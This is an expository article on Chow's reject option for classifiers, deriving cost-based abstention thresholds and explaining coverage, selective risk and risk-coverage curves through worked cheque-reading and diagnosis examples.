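# Chow's reject option and the risk-coverage trade-off in selective classification

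## Abstaining classifiers: the basic terms and where they came from

A classifier is a rule, now usually a trained computer model, that uses a description of a case to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier with a reject option can also give no answer. One of the oldest examples is a machine that reads the numbers printed on bank cheques. It outputs a digit for most characters, but when a character is too smudged it outputs nothing, and a clerk reads the cheque and types in the number.

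A designer would want a reject option because a reject and a misreading have different consequences. A reject takes a few seconds of a clerk's time, while a misreading may take money out of the wrong account, and nobody finds out until a customer complains. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, analyzed this choice mathematically in a 1957 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow was most concerned about undetected errors.

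### The vocabulary

Suppose the machine has measured one printed character. Given that measurement, each digit has some probability of being the one on the cheque, and these probabilities are called posteriors. For a crisp 1, the posterior of "1" might be 0.999. For a blot halfway between a 3 and an 8, the posteriors might be 0.55 for "3", 0.40 for "8" and 0.05 for all other digits together. A posterior combines how common the class is and how likely that class is to produce a measurement like this one. If the posteriors are known exactly, choosing the class with the highest posterior gives the lowest chance of error. That chance is one minus the highest posterior, which is 45% for the blot.

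Real models don't have the exact posteriors, only estimates from training examples or, sometimes, a number that tends to be higher when the answer is right. Any number used to rank cases by how likely the model is to be right is called a confidence score. Bartlett and Wegkamp's *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (2008), for instance, uses a function whose sign gives the class and whose size serves as the confidence. A classifier abstains ("rejects", in older papers) when it gives no answer on a case, usually because its confidence is below a chosen threshold.

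A score used only to rank cases can be on any scale. Chow's rule, however, abstains when the highest posterior probability falls below a threshold determined by the losses assigned to an error and an abstention, so the probability itself has to be accurate. Among cases that score 0.9, the model should be correct about nine times in ten. This agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency is called calibration.

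Suppose the machine reads 1,000 characters. With no threshold, it answers all of them and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 3%. With a threshold, it abstains on 100 characters and answers 900, getting 10 wrong. Coverage, the share of cases the machine answers, is then 90%. Selective risk, the error rate among the answered cases, is 10 in 900, or about 1.1%. A stricter threshold might leave 700 answers with 2 wrong, for a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of about 0.3%.

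Of the 100 characters the machine rejected in the first step, it would have misread 20 and read 80 correctly. Chow made the general point in a second paper, published in 1970 and also in Agrawala's volume. Rejection converts potential errors into rejects, but "seldom one for one", because some correct readings are rejected too. In the invented example, the second step is much less efficient than the first, removing only 8 errors with 200 further abstentions.

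El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, put these quantities into what is now the usual form. A selective classifier is a pair of functions. The first, f, gives a class for every case. The second, g, is 1 where the classifier answers and 0 where it abstains (values in between mean that it answers with that probability). Then

coverage = E[g(X)]

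selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

where X is the case, Y its true class, ℓ the loss (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, in the simplest version), and E the average over all the cases the classifier will meet.

Readers of older work can easily miss the division in the second line. Chow counted misread characters as a share of all characters, including rejects. This makes little difference at high coverage but a large one at low coverage. The first threshold above has an error rate of 1.0% by his count and a selective risk of 1.1%. A classifier that answers a tenth of its cases and gets a tenth of those wrong has an error rate of 1% by his count and a selective risk of 10%.

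*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a case sits between known classes, from novelty rejection, where it is unlike anything the model learned from. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. A coffee stain on a cheque is novel to a classifier that reads characters, and a rule that uses only posteriors can miss it, because the posteriors of the known characters must add up to one even when the mark is not a character.

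### From magnetic ink to "selective classification"

The machine in Chow's 1957 paper read arabic numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink. A permanent magnet magnetised the ink, a read head turned the passing character into a varying voltage, and a delay line held a row of voltage samples so that circuits could work on all of them at once. In a simple design, each possible character has its own channel, which compares the samples with the ideal signal for that character, and the machine picks the channel with the highest output. This is always the right channel if the printing is perfect and the circuits are noiseless, but worn or smeared print can give two channels nearly equal outputs. To guard against errors in such cases, Chow described a rule that rejects the character whenever the second-highest output exceeds a preset fraction of the highest. In current terms, the ratio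 of the two outputs is a confidence score and the preset fraction is its threshold.

No one had shown that this safeguard was the best one, so Chow borrowed from statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald had set out a few years before, and assigned a loss to every possible outcome. A correct reading has the smallest loss, a reject a larger one, and a misreading the largest. The loss can vary between misreadings, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. The best machine calculates the expected loss of each possible action, including rejection, and takes the action with the smallest. When all misreadings have the same loss, this rule is equivalent to the threshold on the highest posterior.

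The same paper sketches a machine that makes no errors. If smears and noise have hard limits, so that a badly printed 3 can only look so much like an 8, the machine can reject every signal that more than one character could have produced and identify the rest with certainty. The drawback is that it may have to reject many signals, depending on how distinct the characters are and how bad the printing gets.

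VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, credits Chow's 1957 paper with first introducing rejection in classification. Hendrickx and colleagues mention 1970 as the early date, but the 1957 paper already has the reject decision, the penalty for rejecting and the optimal rule. Rejection may have been practiced before there was a theory of it, since Chow wrote of rejecting ambiguous data as an ordinary function of a recognition system. By 1962 engineers routinely reported both error and rejection rates. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, published in the *Bell System Technical Journal* that March, describes the "popular procedure" of running the machine on test patterns and using the proportions it misread and rejected to estimate its error and rejection probabilities.

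By 1970 Chow had moved to IBM, and his second paper studied the full trade-off curve, which gives the error rate at every possible reject rate. Engineers had already used such curves to compare recognition methods and to design an optical page reader, but there was little theory about them.

Chow's results assume that the designer knows the underlying probabilities. He conceded in 1957 that a realistic estimate of the noise "is not easy to obtain". El-Yaniv and Wiener reported that over the next decades most researchers built reject mechanisms into particular kinds of model, such as neural networks and support vector machines, and few proved anything about the quality of the resulting trade-off. El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option and asked what can be guaranteed from a finite set of training examples alone.

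They began with noise-free problems, in which some rule in the set under consideration is always right. Their strategy is to abstain on every case where the rules that fit the training data disagree. This resembles Chow's error-free machine, except that it considers rules that fit the data instead of characters that could have produced the signal. The answers it gives are certain to be correct, but as with Chow's machine, the question is how many cases it can answer.

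### Where an abstained case goes

In 1970, Chow wrote that a rejected input could be rescanned or manually inspected. Rescanning only postpones the decision. A rejected input eventually has one of three outcomes, and the value of abstaining depends heavily on which one.

When a classifier abstains, the case may remain undecided. A program that labels photographs, for example, can leave the unclear ones unlabeled with little harm. El-Yaniv and Wiener had such uses in mind when they wrote of applications that "can afford partial coverage of the domain". Coverage and selective risk adequately describe such a system, because it makes errors only on the cases it answers, and the only drawback of abstaining is that some cases go unanswered.

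Deferral is abstention that hands the case to a person, who may decide it alone, as the clerk does. A case handed over this way is a deferred case. The bank then needs to track the system risk, which is the error rate over all cases, including those the person decides. Selective risk leaves out the clerk's errors, and clerks do misread characters, especially since the deferred ones are hard to read. If the clerk in the example misreads 15 of the 100 deferred characters, the bank ends up with 25 errors in 1,000, or 2.5%. That is better than the machine's 3% when it answers everything, but more than twice the selective risk of 1.1%.

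Alternatively, a person may decide the case after seeing the model's output, which could be a tentative answer, a confidence score, or only a notice that the model abstained. A doctor who sees "probably benign, low confidence" beside a scan may read the scan more or less accurately than a doctor who sees only the scan, so an error rate measured on doctors working alone may not apply.

Most of the theory replaces all three with a fixed cost. Bartlett and Wegkamp set the cost of a wrong answer at 1 and the cost of an abstention at d, a number that the designer should know in advance. With two classes d never needs to exceed ½, since a coin toss costs ½ on average and would be the cheaper choice. In the notation of El-Yaniv and Wiener, with Φ for coverage and R for selective risk, the average cost per case is

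d(1 − Φ) + RΦ.

With d = 0.1, the hypothetical cheque reader has a loss of 0.030 per character if it always answers, 0.020 at the first threshold and 0.032 at the stricter one. So at this value of d, the stricter threshold is worse than never abstaining, despite its low selective risk.

All of this depends on d, the penalty for abstaining. In Bartlett and Wegkamp's example of medical diagnosis, d would cover additional tests and perhaps a delay in treatment. Neither accounts for a wrong diagnosis by the doctor who takes over. A designer can add an average human error rate to d, but d is still the same for every abstained case, while people find some cases much harder than others, quite possibly the same ones the model finds hard.

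El-Yaniv and Wiener also noted that in many applications nobody can assign a precise cost to a rejection. Two alternatives avoid the need for one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the first the bounded-improvement model, which sets a ceiling on selective risk and answers as many cases as possible beneath it. The second, the bounded-abstention model, fixes the coverage and minimizes errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener gave a reason to prefer such models: rejected cases may go to a human expert, who can handle only so many. Their example does not include an error rate for the expert. Whether any of these models works well when the expert also errs depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how people behave.

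### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, for example that the designer knows the posterior probabilities or that future cases come from the same source as past ones. It cannot show that those assumptions hold in a given bank or hospital. Benchmark tests run models on labelled cases from outside the training data, so they can show which confidence score gives the lower selective risk at the same coverage. But they usually leave abstained cases out of the error count.

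A simulation can include the mistakes people make on cases where the model abstains. The researcher takes cases that people have already decided and, wherever the model abstains, uses the recorded human decision. The human mistakes are therefore real, and the system risk can be calculated by counting errors. A simulation cannot capture how people's behaviour might change once a model chooses their cases, because the recorded decisions come from people who worked without it. An experiment can measure such changes by randomly assigning people to different arrangements and comparing their decisions, though it usually has a modest number of participants, who know they are in a study.

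Systems in use handle real workloads with real stakes, but they seldom have a comparison group. Often nobody learns the correct answer, especially for cases that the machine answered confidently and no person reviewed.

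## What Chow proved: when it pays to abstain

Chow assumed that the designer knows the posterior probabilities exactly. Under that assumption, the best rule abstains on a case when the expected loss from classifying it is greater than the loss from abstaining.

### Deriving the rule

Let a correct answer cost C_c, an error C_e and an abstention C_r, with C_c the smallest of the three and C_e the largest. Suppose a class has posterior p on the case at hand. A classifier that answers with this class will be right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so

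expected cost of answering = p·C_c + (1 − p)·C_e = C_c + (1 − p)(C_e − C_c).

This cost falls as p rises. If the classifier answers at all, then, it should answer with the class that has the highest posterior. Call that posterior m. Abstaining costs C_r whatever the true class is, so answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when

C_c + (1 − m)(C_e − C_c) ≤ C_r,

which rearranges to

1 − m ≤ t, where t = (C_r − C_c) / (C_e − C_c).

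This is Chow's rule. The left side is the chance that the best available answer is wrong. The right side is the extra cost of an abstention over a correct answer, as a fraction of the extra cost of an error. Suppose a correct reading of a cheque costs the bank 1 cent, sending it to a clerk costs 21 cents and a misreading costs $1.01. Then t = 20/100 = 0.2, and the machine should answer whenever its best guess has at most a 20% chance of being wrong.

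No rule has a lower average cost than one that takes the lowest-cost action on every case. The average cost is a sum of one term per case, and what the machine does with one cheque doesn't change the costs or the options for the next. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, uses the same argument to show that, for any fixed model and any way of scoring its mistakes, the best rule is to abstain when the model's expected loss on a case reaches the cost of abstaining. The argument depends on this independence between cases. If the clerk can handle only 100 cheques a day, abstaining on one leaves one fewer place for the others, which is the capped problem discussed below.

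With K classes, the rule never abstains if t is above 1 − 1/K. The posteriors add up to one, so the highest is at least 1/K and the chance of error is at most 1 − 1/K, which is below t. For two classes the limit is ½, the error rate of a coin toss, as in Bartlett and Wegkamp's setting. For ten digits it is 0.9, so abstaining can be worthwhile even when its penalty is nearly as large as the penalty for a misreading.

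When t is between ½ and that limit, the rule can give an answer that is probably wrong. With ten digits and t = 0.7, for example, it answers "3" on a character whose posterior for "3" is only 0.35. This is correct given the losses, since guessing has an expected loss of 0.65 and sending the character to the clerk has a loss of 0.70. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, exclude such settings by assuming that t is below ½, so a classifier with less than an even chance of being right always abstains. They consider this range suitable when the aim is to avoid harmful mistakes.

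### A worked example

Suppose the highest posterior probability is 0.99 on 500 cases, 0.90 on 300 and 0.60 on 200. A classifier that answers all 1,000 will make, on average, 5 errors in the first group, 30 in the second and 80 in the third, for a total of 115.

Now suppose the loss is 1 for an error, 0.2 for an abstention and 0 for a correct answer, so t = 0.2. The chances of error in the three groups are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40. Only the last exceeds t, so the classifier abstains on those 200 cases and answers the other 800, with 35 expected errors. Its selective risk is 35/800, or about 4.4%. The expected loss is 35 from errors plus 200 × 0.2 = 40 from abstentions, for a total of 75.

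| Groups answered | Values of t that lead to this | Abstentions | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost if an abstention costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.01 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 200 |
| 0.99 only | 0.01 up to 0.10 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 105 |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.10 up to 0.40 | 200 | 35 | 4.4% | 75 |
| All | 0.40 and above | 0 | 115 | 11.5% | 115 |

Abstaining on the 200 hardest cases prevents 80 errors and adds a penalty equivalent to 40 errors. Also abstaining on the 300 cases in the middle group would prevent 30 more errors but add a penalty equivalent to 60, so it would not be worthwhile even though selective risk would fall to 1%.

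The second column also shows that the designer doesn't need a very precise cost here. Any abstention cost between a tenth and four tenths of an error leads to the same decisions, because the example has only three kinds of case and their posteriors are far apart. In real data the posteriors usually spread over the whole range, so a small change in t changes the decision on some cases.

### The relation between errors and abstentions

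Chow's 1970 paper linked the two rates that engineers had been plotting against each other. In Chow's notation, R(t) is the share of all cases on which the rule abstains at threshold t, and E(t) is the share of all cases it answers wrongly. (El-Yaniv and Wiener use R for selective risk instead, and E here is not an average.) Coverage is 1 − R(t), and selective risk is E(t) / (1 − R(t)).

Write s for the chance that the best answer to a case is wrong, so s = 1 − m. At threshold t the classifier answers every case with s up to t. Now raise the threshold gradually from zero. As it passes from s to s + ds, the classifier starts to answer a thin slice of cases on which it used to abstain. The abstention share falls by the size of that slice, so the slice has size −dR(s), with a minus sign because R is falling. Each case in the slice has a chance s of getting a wrong answer, so the slice adds −s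 dR(s) to the error share. Adding up all the slices from 0 to t gives

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s).

In the worked example, R drops by 0.5 at s = 0.01 and by 0.3 at s = 0.10 before the threshold reaches 0.2. The integral is therefore 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.035, which is the 35 errors in 1,000.

The last slice before t has an error chance of t, so dE = −t dR, or

dE/dR = −t.

On a plot of the error share against the abstention share, the slope at any point is minus the threshold that produced the point. At t = 0.2, abstaining on 100 more borderline cases removes 20 errors and gives up 80 correct answers. The slope makes precise Chow's remark that rejection seldom converts errors "one for one". It also explains why the threshold should equal the cost ratio. If an abstention is penalized a fifth as much as an error, the right place to stop is t = 0.2, where it takes five abstentions to remove one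 error.

As the classifier abstains more, t gets smaller and the curve gets flatter, so further abstentions reduce error less. In the three-group example, the curve has a straight piece for each group, with slopes −0.4, −0.1 and −0.01. No piece has a slope of exactly −0.2, so the best point for t = 0.2 is the corner between the −0.4 and −0.1 pieces. Abstaining on the first group removes an average of 0.4 errors per abstention, which is more than t, while abstaining on the second would remove only 0.1.

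Every answered case has an error chance of at most t, so the selective risk can't exceed t. It is usually well below t (4.4% against 20% in the example) because most answered cases are easier than the borderline ones. If the posteriors are right, the designer can also calculate the error rate without knowing any of the true classes. R(t) depends only on how many cases have a top posterior below 1 − t, and Chow's relation gives the error rate from those counts alone. A bank, for example, could work out its machine's error rate from unlabelled cheques.

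We can also use that last condition to test the posteriors. If a clerk checks a sample and finds far more errors than the integral predicts, the machine's posteriors are too high.

### When some errors cost more than others

So far every error has cost the same. In a medical test for a disease, missing the disease is usually worse than a false alarm. Let p be the posterior of disease, c_FN the cost of a missed case, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_R the cost of abstaining, with correct answers free. Then

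answering "disease" costs (1 − p)·c_FP on average,

answering "healthy" costs p·c_FN on average,

and abstaining costs c_R. Comparing each answer with abstention gives two thresholds:

answer "healthy" if p ≤ c_R / c_FN,

answer "disease" if p ≥ 1 − c_R / c_FP,

and abstain in between. With equal error costs of 1 and an abstention cost of d, these become d and 1 − d, the symmetric version of Chow's rule. With a missed case at 10, a false alarm at 1 and a referral at 0.3, the classifier answers "healthy" only when p is at most 0.03 and "disease" only when p is at least 0.70.

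The asymmetry matters most for rare conditions. Suppose the evidence is never strong enough to push the posterior of some disease above 0.15. With equal error costs and t = 0.2, the rule answers "healthy" for every patient, so nobody with the disease is diagnosed or referred. With the unequal costs above, the classifier still never answers "disease", but it refers everyone whose posterior is above 0.03. The proof is still correct for equal costs, but equal costs are the wrong choice here because they make the rule minimize the total number of errors plus the cost of abstaining, and a rare class contributes very few errors to the total.

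Abstaining is worthwhile only if the lower threshold, c_R / c_FN, is smaller than the upper threshold, 1 − c_R / c_FP. Otherwise, for every value of p, at least one of the two answers has an expected cost no higher than that of abstaining. The same idea extends to many classes and any table of error costs. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest expected cost, or abstains if that cost exceeds the cost of abstaining.

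Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, found the two thresholds without posteriors, using the classifier's ROC curve. This curve plots the share of positives that the classifier flags against the share of negatives that it flags, as the threshold on its score moves. The slope at any point is the increase in the first share per unit increase in the second. The costs and how common the disease is determine the slope at which answering "disease" more often stops being worthwhile, and another slope for answering "healthy". Each slope corresponds to a point on the curve, and that point gives a threshold on the score.

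Tortorella tried this on records of 768 women of Pima Indian heritage, 268 of them with diabetes, using a small neural network and seven sets of costs. Abstaining never helped in four of the sets, where correct answers brought a large benefit compared with the losses from errors. In one of these, a correct diagnosis of diabetes was worth 400 and a correct "healthy" 200, while a missed case lost 50, a false alarm 25 and an abstention 12.5. If p is the probability of diabetes, answering "disease" beats abstaining whenever p is above about 0.03, and answering "healthy" beats it whenever p is below 0.85, so at least one answer is always better than abstaining. Abstaining loses 12.5 and also gives up the possible benefit of a correct answer, which is easy to overlook when correct answers are set to cost zero by habit.

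In the other three sets, where errors lost more and benefits were smaller, abstaining improved the average result. In one of these, a missed case lost 200 and a false alarm lost 100. The classifier abstained on about half of the women with diabetes and about half of those without, and the average loss fell from 7.2 to 4.0. The test cases were the fifth of the records that the network had not trained on, about 150 women, and the ROC curve was built from the same records. These figures therefore illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) later connected Tortorella's approach with a generalized form of Chow's rule.

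### Three ways to state the goal

Everything above assumes a fixed cost for abstaining. When nobody can supply one, the designer can instead cap the selective risk, or cap abstention by setting a minimum coverage.

Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, proposed minimizing the expected cost or, alternatively, minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. For a long time, the best strategies under a cap on abstention or a cap on risk were known only in special cases, such as problems without noise. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved that, in general, minimizing expected cost and optimizing under either cap lead to the same kind of strategy. The classifier picks the class with the smallest expected loss (with equal error costs, the one with the highest posterior). It answers if that loss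 is below a single threshold and abstains if it is above. Exactly at the threshold, it answers with some fixed probability.

Suppose abstention is capped, and a rule answers a case with a 30% chance of error but abstains on an equally common case with a 10% chance. Answering the second case instead of the first keeps coverage the same and reduces errors. The best rule allows no such improvement, so it answers cases in order of their chance of error, lowest first, until it reaches the required coverage. When risk is capped, the rule answers cases in the same order until the average error rate among its answers reaches the ceiling.

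In the worked example, suppose the clerks can take only 100 of the 1,000 cases. The classifier answers the 800 easier cases and must also answer 100 of the 200 hard ones. All 200 look equally hard, so it answers each with probability ½. It makes an expected 35 errors on the easier cases and 40 on the hard ones, for a total of 75 in 900 answers, or a selective risk of 8.3%.

Now suppose instead that the bank sets a ceiling of 5% on selective risk. The 800 easier cases have 35 expected errors, and 5% of 800 is 40, so there is some slack. The classifier uses it to answer x of the hard cases, where

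(35 + 0.4x) / (800 + x) = 0.05,

which gives x of about 14. It therefore answers each hard case with a probability of about 7%. This is a strange way to treat a customer's cheque, and with real scores it would seldom come up, because Franc, Prusa and Voracek show that randomizing is unnecessary when exact ties have zero probability. A fixed cost never requires it at all, since at the threshold both actions cost the same.

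The 5% ceiling limits the average error rate over the cases the classifier answers. The optimal rule answers the whole 0.90 group, where the chance of error is 10%, and even a few cases where it is 40%, because the very easy cases keep the average down. This may surprise someone who expected the classifier to answer only when its chance of error was below 5%. If the bank had instead said that an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier would have left all 200 hard cases alone. A cap always implies some judgment of how bad an abstention is compared with an error, and the person who chose the cap may not agree with it.

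Charoenphakdee and colleagues remark that the best solution under a capped risk is not necessarily Chow's rule, which seems to contradict Franc, Prusa and Voracek's result. The remark is correct if Chow's rule means the threshold set by a stated cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek's result concerns the form of the strategy, and the three goals can still require different thresholds.

Their proof also covers classifiers that don't choose the best class. For any fixed classifier, the best way to add abstention is again a threshold, this time on r(x), the chance that its answer to case x is wrong. Constructing that rule requires only a score that puts cases in the same order as r(x), which Franc, Prusa and Voracek call a proper uncertainty score. It doesn't have to be a probability. If a model's scores are wildly overconfident but still in the right order, a designer with some labelled cases can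 find the cutoff that gives the required coverage or selective risk. If the cost ratio is instead fixed at 0.2, the designer needs the labelled cases to find the score at which the error rate passes 20%, because that point can't be found from the order alone.

### When the posteriors are only estimates

No real classifier has exact posteriors, but an error in the estimates changes the decision only if it puts a posterior on the wrong side of a threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give an example with two classes and an abstention cost of 0.2. Once the designer knows that the posterior of the positive class is above 0.8, the decision is the same whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

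If an error has a loss of 1, an abstention t and a correct answer 0, then answering a case with a true error probability of s has an expected loss of s, and abstaining has a loss of t. Making the wrong choice therefore adds |s − t| to the expected loss, which is small when s is close to t. In the worked example, a model that gave the 200 hard cases a posterior of 0.70 instead of 0.60 would still abstain on all of them, so its loss would not change. If it gave them 0.85, it would answer all 200 and add an average of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 per case. That is 40 in total, which raises the expected loss from 75 to 115, although the model's posteriors would imply only 65 errors.

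The simplest approach is to plug the estimated posteriors into Chow's rule as if they were true. Herbei and Wegkamp analyzed this plug-in rule in 2006 for two classes, where it abstains when the posterior of the positive class is between d and 1 − d. As Bartlett and Wegkamp summarize the result, how fast the rule approaches the lowest possible cost depends on how accurate the estimates are and how the true posterior behaves around d and 1 − d. A small estimation error can change a decision only near those two values, so if few cases have posteriors there, the rule improves quickly as the training data grow. The result describes performance with increasing amounts of data and doesn't guarantee how well a particular model trained on a particular sample will perform.

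Uniform overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. If the estimated posterior always rises with the true one, changing the threshold recovers the ideal rule. In the example above, a model might assign 0.85 to the hard group, 0.97 to the middle group and 0.999 to the easy group. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 then restores the original decisions.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, studied errors in posterior estimates that no single threshold can correct. In their example, two classes overlap, and in the overlap the estimated posterior is too high for class 1 and too low for class 2. Suppose the ideal threshold on the true posterior is 0.80. The model assigns 0.85 to a class 1 case whose true posterior is 0.75, and 0.75 to a class 2 case whose true posterior is 0.85. The classifier should abstain on the class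 1 case and answer the class 2 case, but any single cutoff low enough to accept the class 2 case also accepts the class 1 case.

Their remedy is a separate threshold for each predicted class. If the error is 0.10 in each direction, a cutoff of 0.90 for answers of "class 1" and 0.70 for answers of "class 2" recovers the ideal decisions exactly. Fumera and colleagues state that for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate on the answered cases as Chow's single threshold, and they cite an internal report for the proof. This claim is not very strong, because setting all the class thresholds equal gives Chow's rule, so the best set can't be worse. The two-class drawing shows that it can be strictly better.

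Whether class thresholds are better in practice depends on choosing them well from limited data. Fumera and colleagues tested the idea on 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell in England, each showing one of five kinds of ground cover, such as potatoes, carrots or bare soil. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network on about half of the pixels. Their search for thresholds started with no rejections and repeatedly raised whichever threshold gained the most accuracy per extra rejection. At every rejection rate up to 20%, the class thresholds gave both classifiers higher accuracy than the single threshold did.

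However, they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. The class-specific rule had five thresholds to fit to those pixels and Chow's rule had one, so we should expect some of the advantage to come from the fitting alone. The experiment doesn't show how much would remain on new pixels. Class thresholds also can't help when the errors vary within a class, for example if the model is overconfident about potatoes in wet fields and underconfident about potatoes in dry ones.

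### Learning the rule without the posteriors

If only the side of the threshold matters, one might train a classifier to find the side directly, without estimating the posteriors. The obvious way is to choose the classifier with the lowest total cost on the training cases, counting 1 for an error and d for an abstention. Bartlett and Wegkamp point out that this is hard to compute, because the cost jumps between 0, d and 1 and leaves a search procedure no slope to follow. They replaced it with a convex cost, so that a search can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its neighbors but not the lowest overall.

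Their classifier has two classes, which they label −1 and +1, and computes a number f for each case. The sign of f is the answer, and a value near zero means abstain. Let z be f multiplied by the true label, so that z is positive when the answer is right. The cost is then

1 − az if z is below 0,

1 − z if z is between 0 and 1,

0 if z is 1 or more,

with a = (1 − d)/d. At d = ½ the slope a is 1, and this is the standard hinge loss that support vector machines use. A cheaper abstention makes the penalty for confident mistakes steeper. At d = 0.2 it is four times as steep as the slope between 0 and 1.

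Why does this particular slope lead to Chow's rule? Take a case where the posterior of +1 is η. The average of the cost over the two possible labels is a line with corners at f = −1, 0 and 1, so its lowest point is at one of the corners (or along a whole piece, if there is a tie). At the three corners the average cost comes to

η/d at f = −1,

1 at f = 0,

(1 − η)/d at f = 1.

The value at f = 1 is below 1 exactly when 1 − η, the chance that "+1" is wrong, is less than d, the cost of abstaining. With η = 0.90 and d = 0.2, the values at f = −1, 0 and 1 are 4.5, 1 and 0.5, so the best f is 1 and the classifier answers. With η = 0.60 they are 3, 1 and 2, so the best f is 0 and it abstains. The ideal f takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, so it shows only which of the three regions the posterior falls in.

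A trained f won't reach the ideal, so Bartlett and Wegkamp also bounded the effect of the shortfall. If the classifier abstains when f is between −½ and ½, its true expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most 2d times the amount by which its expected convex loss exceeds the lowest possible convex loss. At d = 0.2 that factor is 0.4. Both minimums are over every possible function f, but a support vector machine searches a smaller set. If that set contains nothing close to Chow's rule, the bound may be too loose to be of much use.

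Charoenphakdee and colleagues extended the idea to many classes with a different construction. In a two-class problem where a false positive costs α and a false negative costs 1 − α, the best classifier answers positive exactly when the posterior of the positive class is above α. For K classes, they use K of these classifiers, each separating one class from all the others, with α = 1 − c, where c is the cost of abstaining. The system predicts the class whose classifier answers positive and abstains if none does. When c is below ½, the threshold is above ½, so no two classifiers can both answer positive, because two posteriors can't both exceed ½. At c = 0.2, wrongly accepting a class costs 0.8 and wrongly rejecting it costs 0.2, a four-to-one ratio that equals Bartlett and Wegkamp's slope at d = 0.2.

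The guarantee that at most one classifier is positive holds for the ideal classifiers, but trained ones can conflict. In exchange, the designer can train them with any loss that is sound for ordinary classification, including some from which posteriors can't be recovered. Charoenphakdee and colleagues wanted this freedom because posteriors can be hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks, and because some of the losses that can't supply them cope better with mislabelled training data.

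Both methods fix the cost of abstaining before training begins. A hospital whose model estimates posteriors well can move the threshold when referrals become more expensive. If its classifier learned only which side of one threshold the posterior falls on, the hospital has to retrain it.

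## What the risk-coverage curve measures

Chow's rule gives one threshold for a given rejection cost. The risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every threshold, so a designer can compare thresholds before anyone has set that cost.

### Building the curve

When n labelled test cases are sorted from most to least confident, accepting the first k gives a coverage of k/n and a selective risk equal to the number of errors among those k divided by k. Accepting the next case has the same effect as lowering the confidence threshold just enough to include it.

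In the worked example with 1,000 cases, the classifier first accepts the 500 cases whose highest posterior is 0.99. It gets about 5 of them wrong, so the curve is flat at 1% up to 50% coverage. Adding the 300 cases at 0.90 raises the risk to 4.4% at 80% coverage, and adding the last 200, at 0.60, raises it to 11.5% at full coverage. The curve bends between these points. At 65% coverage, the classifier has accepted half of the 0.90 cases, and the risk is 20 errors in 650, or 3.1%.

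Selective risk doesn't always fall when coverage falls, because it is a running average of the error rate over the answered cases. If the answered cases have an average error rate R and the next slice has an error rate m, adding the slice raises selective risk when m is above R and lowers it when m is below R. A stricter threshold therefore lowers selective risk only if the cases it removes have a higher error rate than those that remain.

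Suppose the classifier in the example is also given 50 cases of a kind it has never seen, assigns them all a confidence of 0.999 and gets half of them wrong. These 50 now come first in the list. The curve starts at around 50%, drops to 30 errors in 550 (5.5%) once the easy group is included, and then climbs to 13.3% at full coverage. The risk is at least 5.5% at every threshold, and raising the threshold above the one that gives 5.5% increases the risk.

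The left end of the curve can also vary a lot by chance, because it averages very few cases. If the most confident answer is wrong, the curve begins at 100% and falls to 50% after two cases and 33% after three, even if every other answer is right.

The curve also depends on what counts as an error, because a confidence score that orders cases well for one loss can order them badly for another. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, studied models that identify molecules from mass spectra. Their model predicts a "fingerprint" of chemical substructures and uses it to rank candidate molecules from a database. When an error meant that the true molecule was missing from the top of the ranking, the best confidence scores measured uncertainty about the ranking. When the loss was a poor match between fingerprints, scores that measured uncertainty about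 the fingerprint did best.

### The oracle curve

How low could the curve possibly go? Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an oracle that keeps the classifier's answers but accepts every correct one before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy over all cases is a, the oracle's selective risk at coverage c is

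0 if c ≤ a,

1 − a/c if c > a.

In the worked example, a is 0.885, so the oracle makes no errors up to 88.5% coverage. Its risk then rises to 11.5% at full coverage, the same as every other selector's.

The classifier in that example has exact posteriors, but its risk is still well above the oracle's. At 88.5% coverage it has answered 85 of the hard cases and made an expected 69 errors in 885 answers, a risk of 7.8%, while the oracle's risk is zero. The classifier can't avoid this gap, because all 200 hard cases have a highest posterior of 0.60. Of every ten characters with these measurements, six are the digit it predicts and four are not, and nothing in the measurements separates the two groups. The oracle can rank the 120 correct answers ahead of the 80 wrong ones only because it uses the true labels.

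Statisticians call this leftover randomness Bayes noise, or label noise when careless labelling causes it. Where there is noise, the curve from exact posteriors is, on average, the lowest that any score computed from the features can produce. The oracle curve is lower still, and better modelling cannot close the gap between the two.

### Turning the curve into one number

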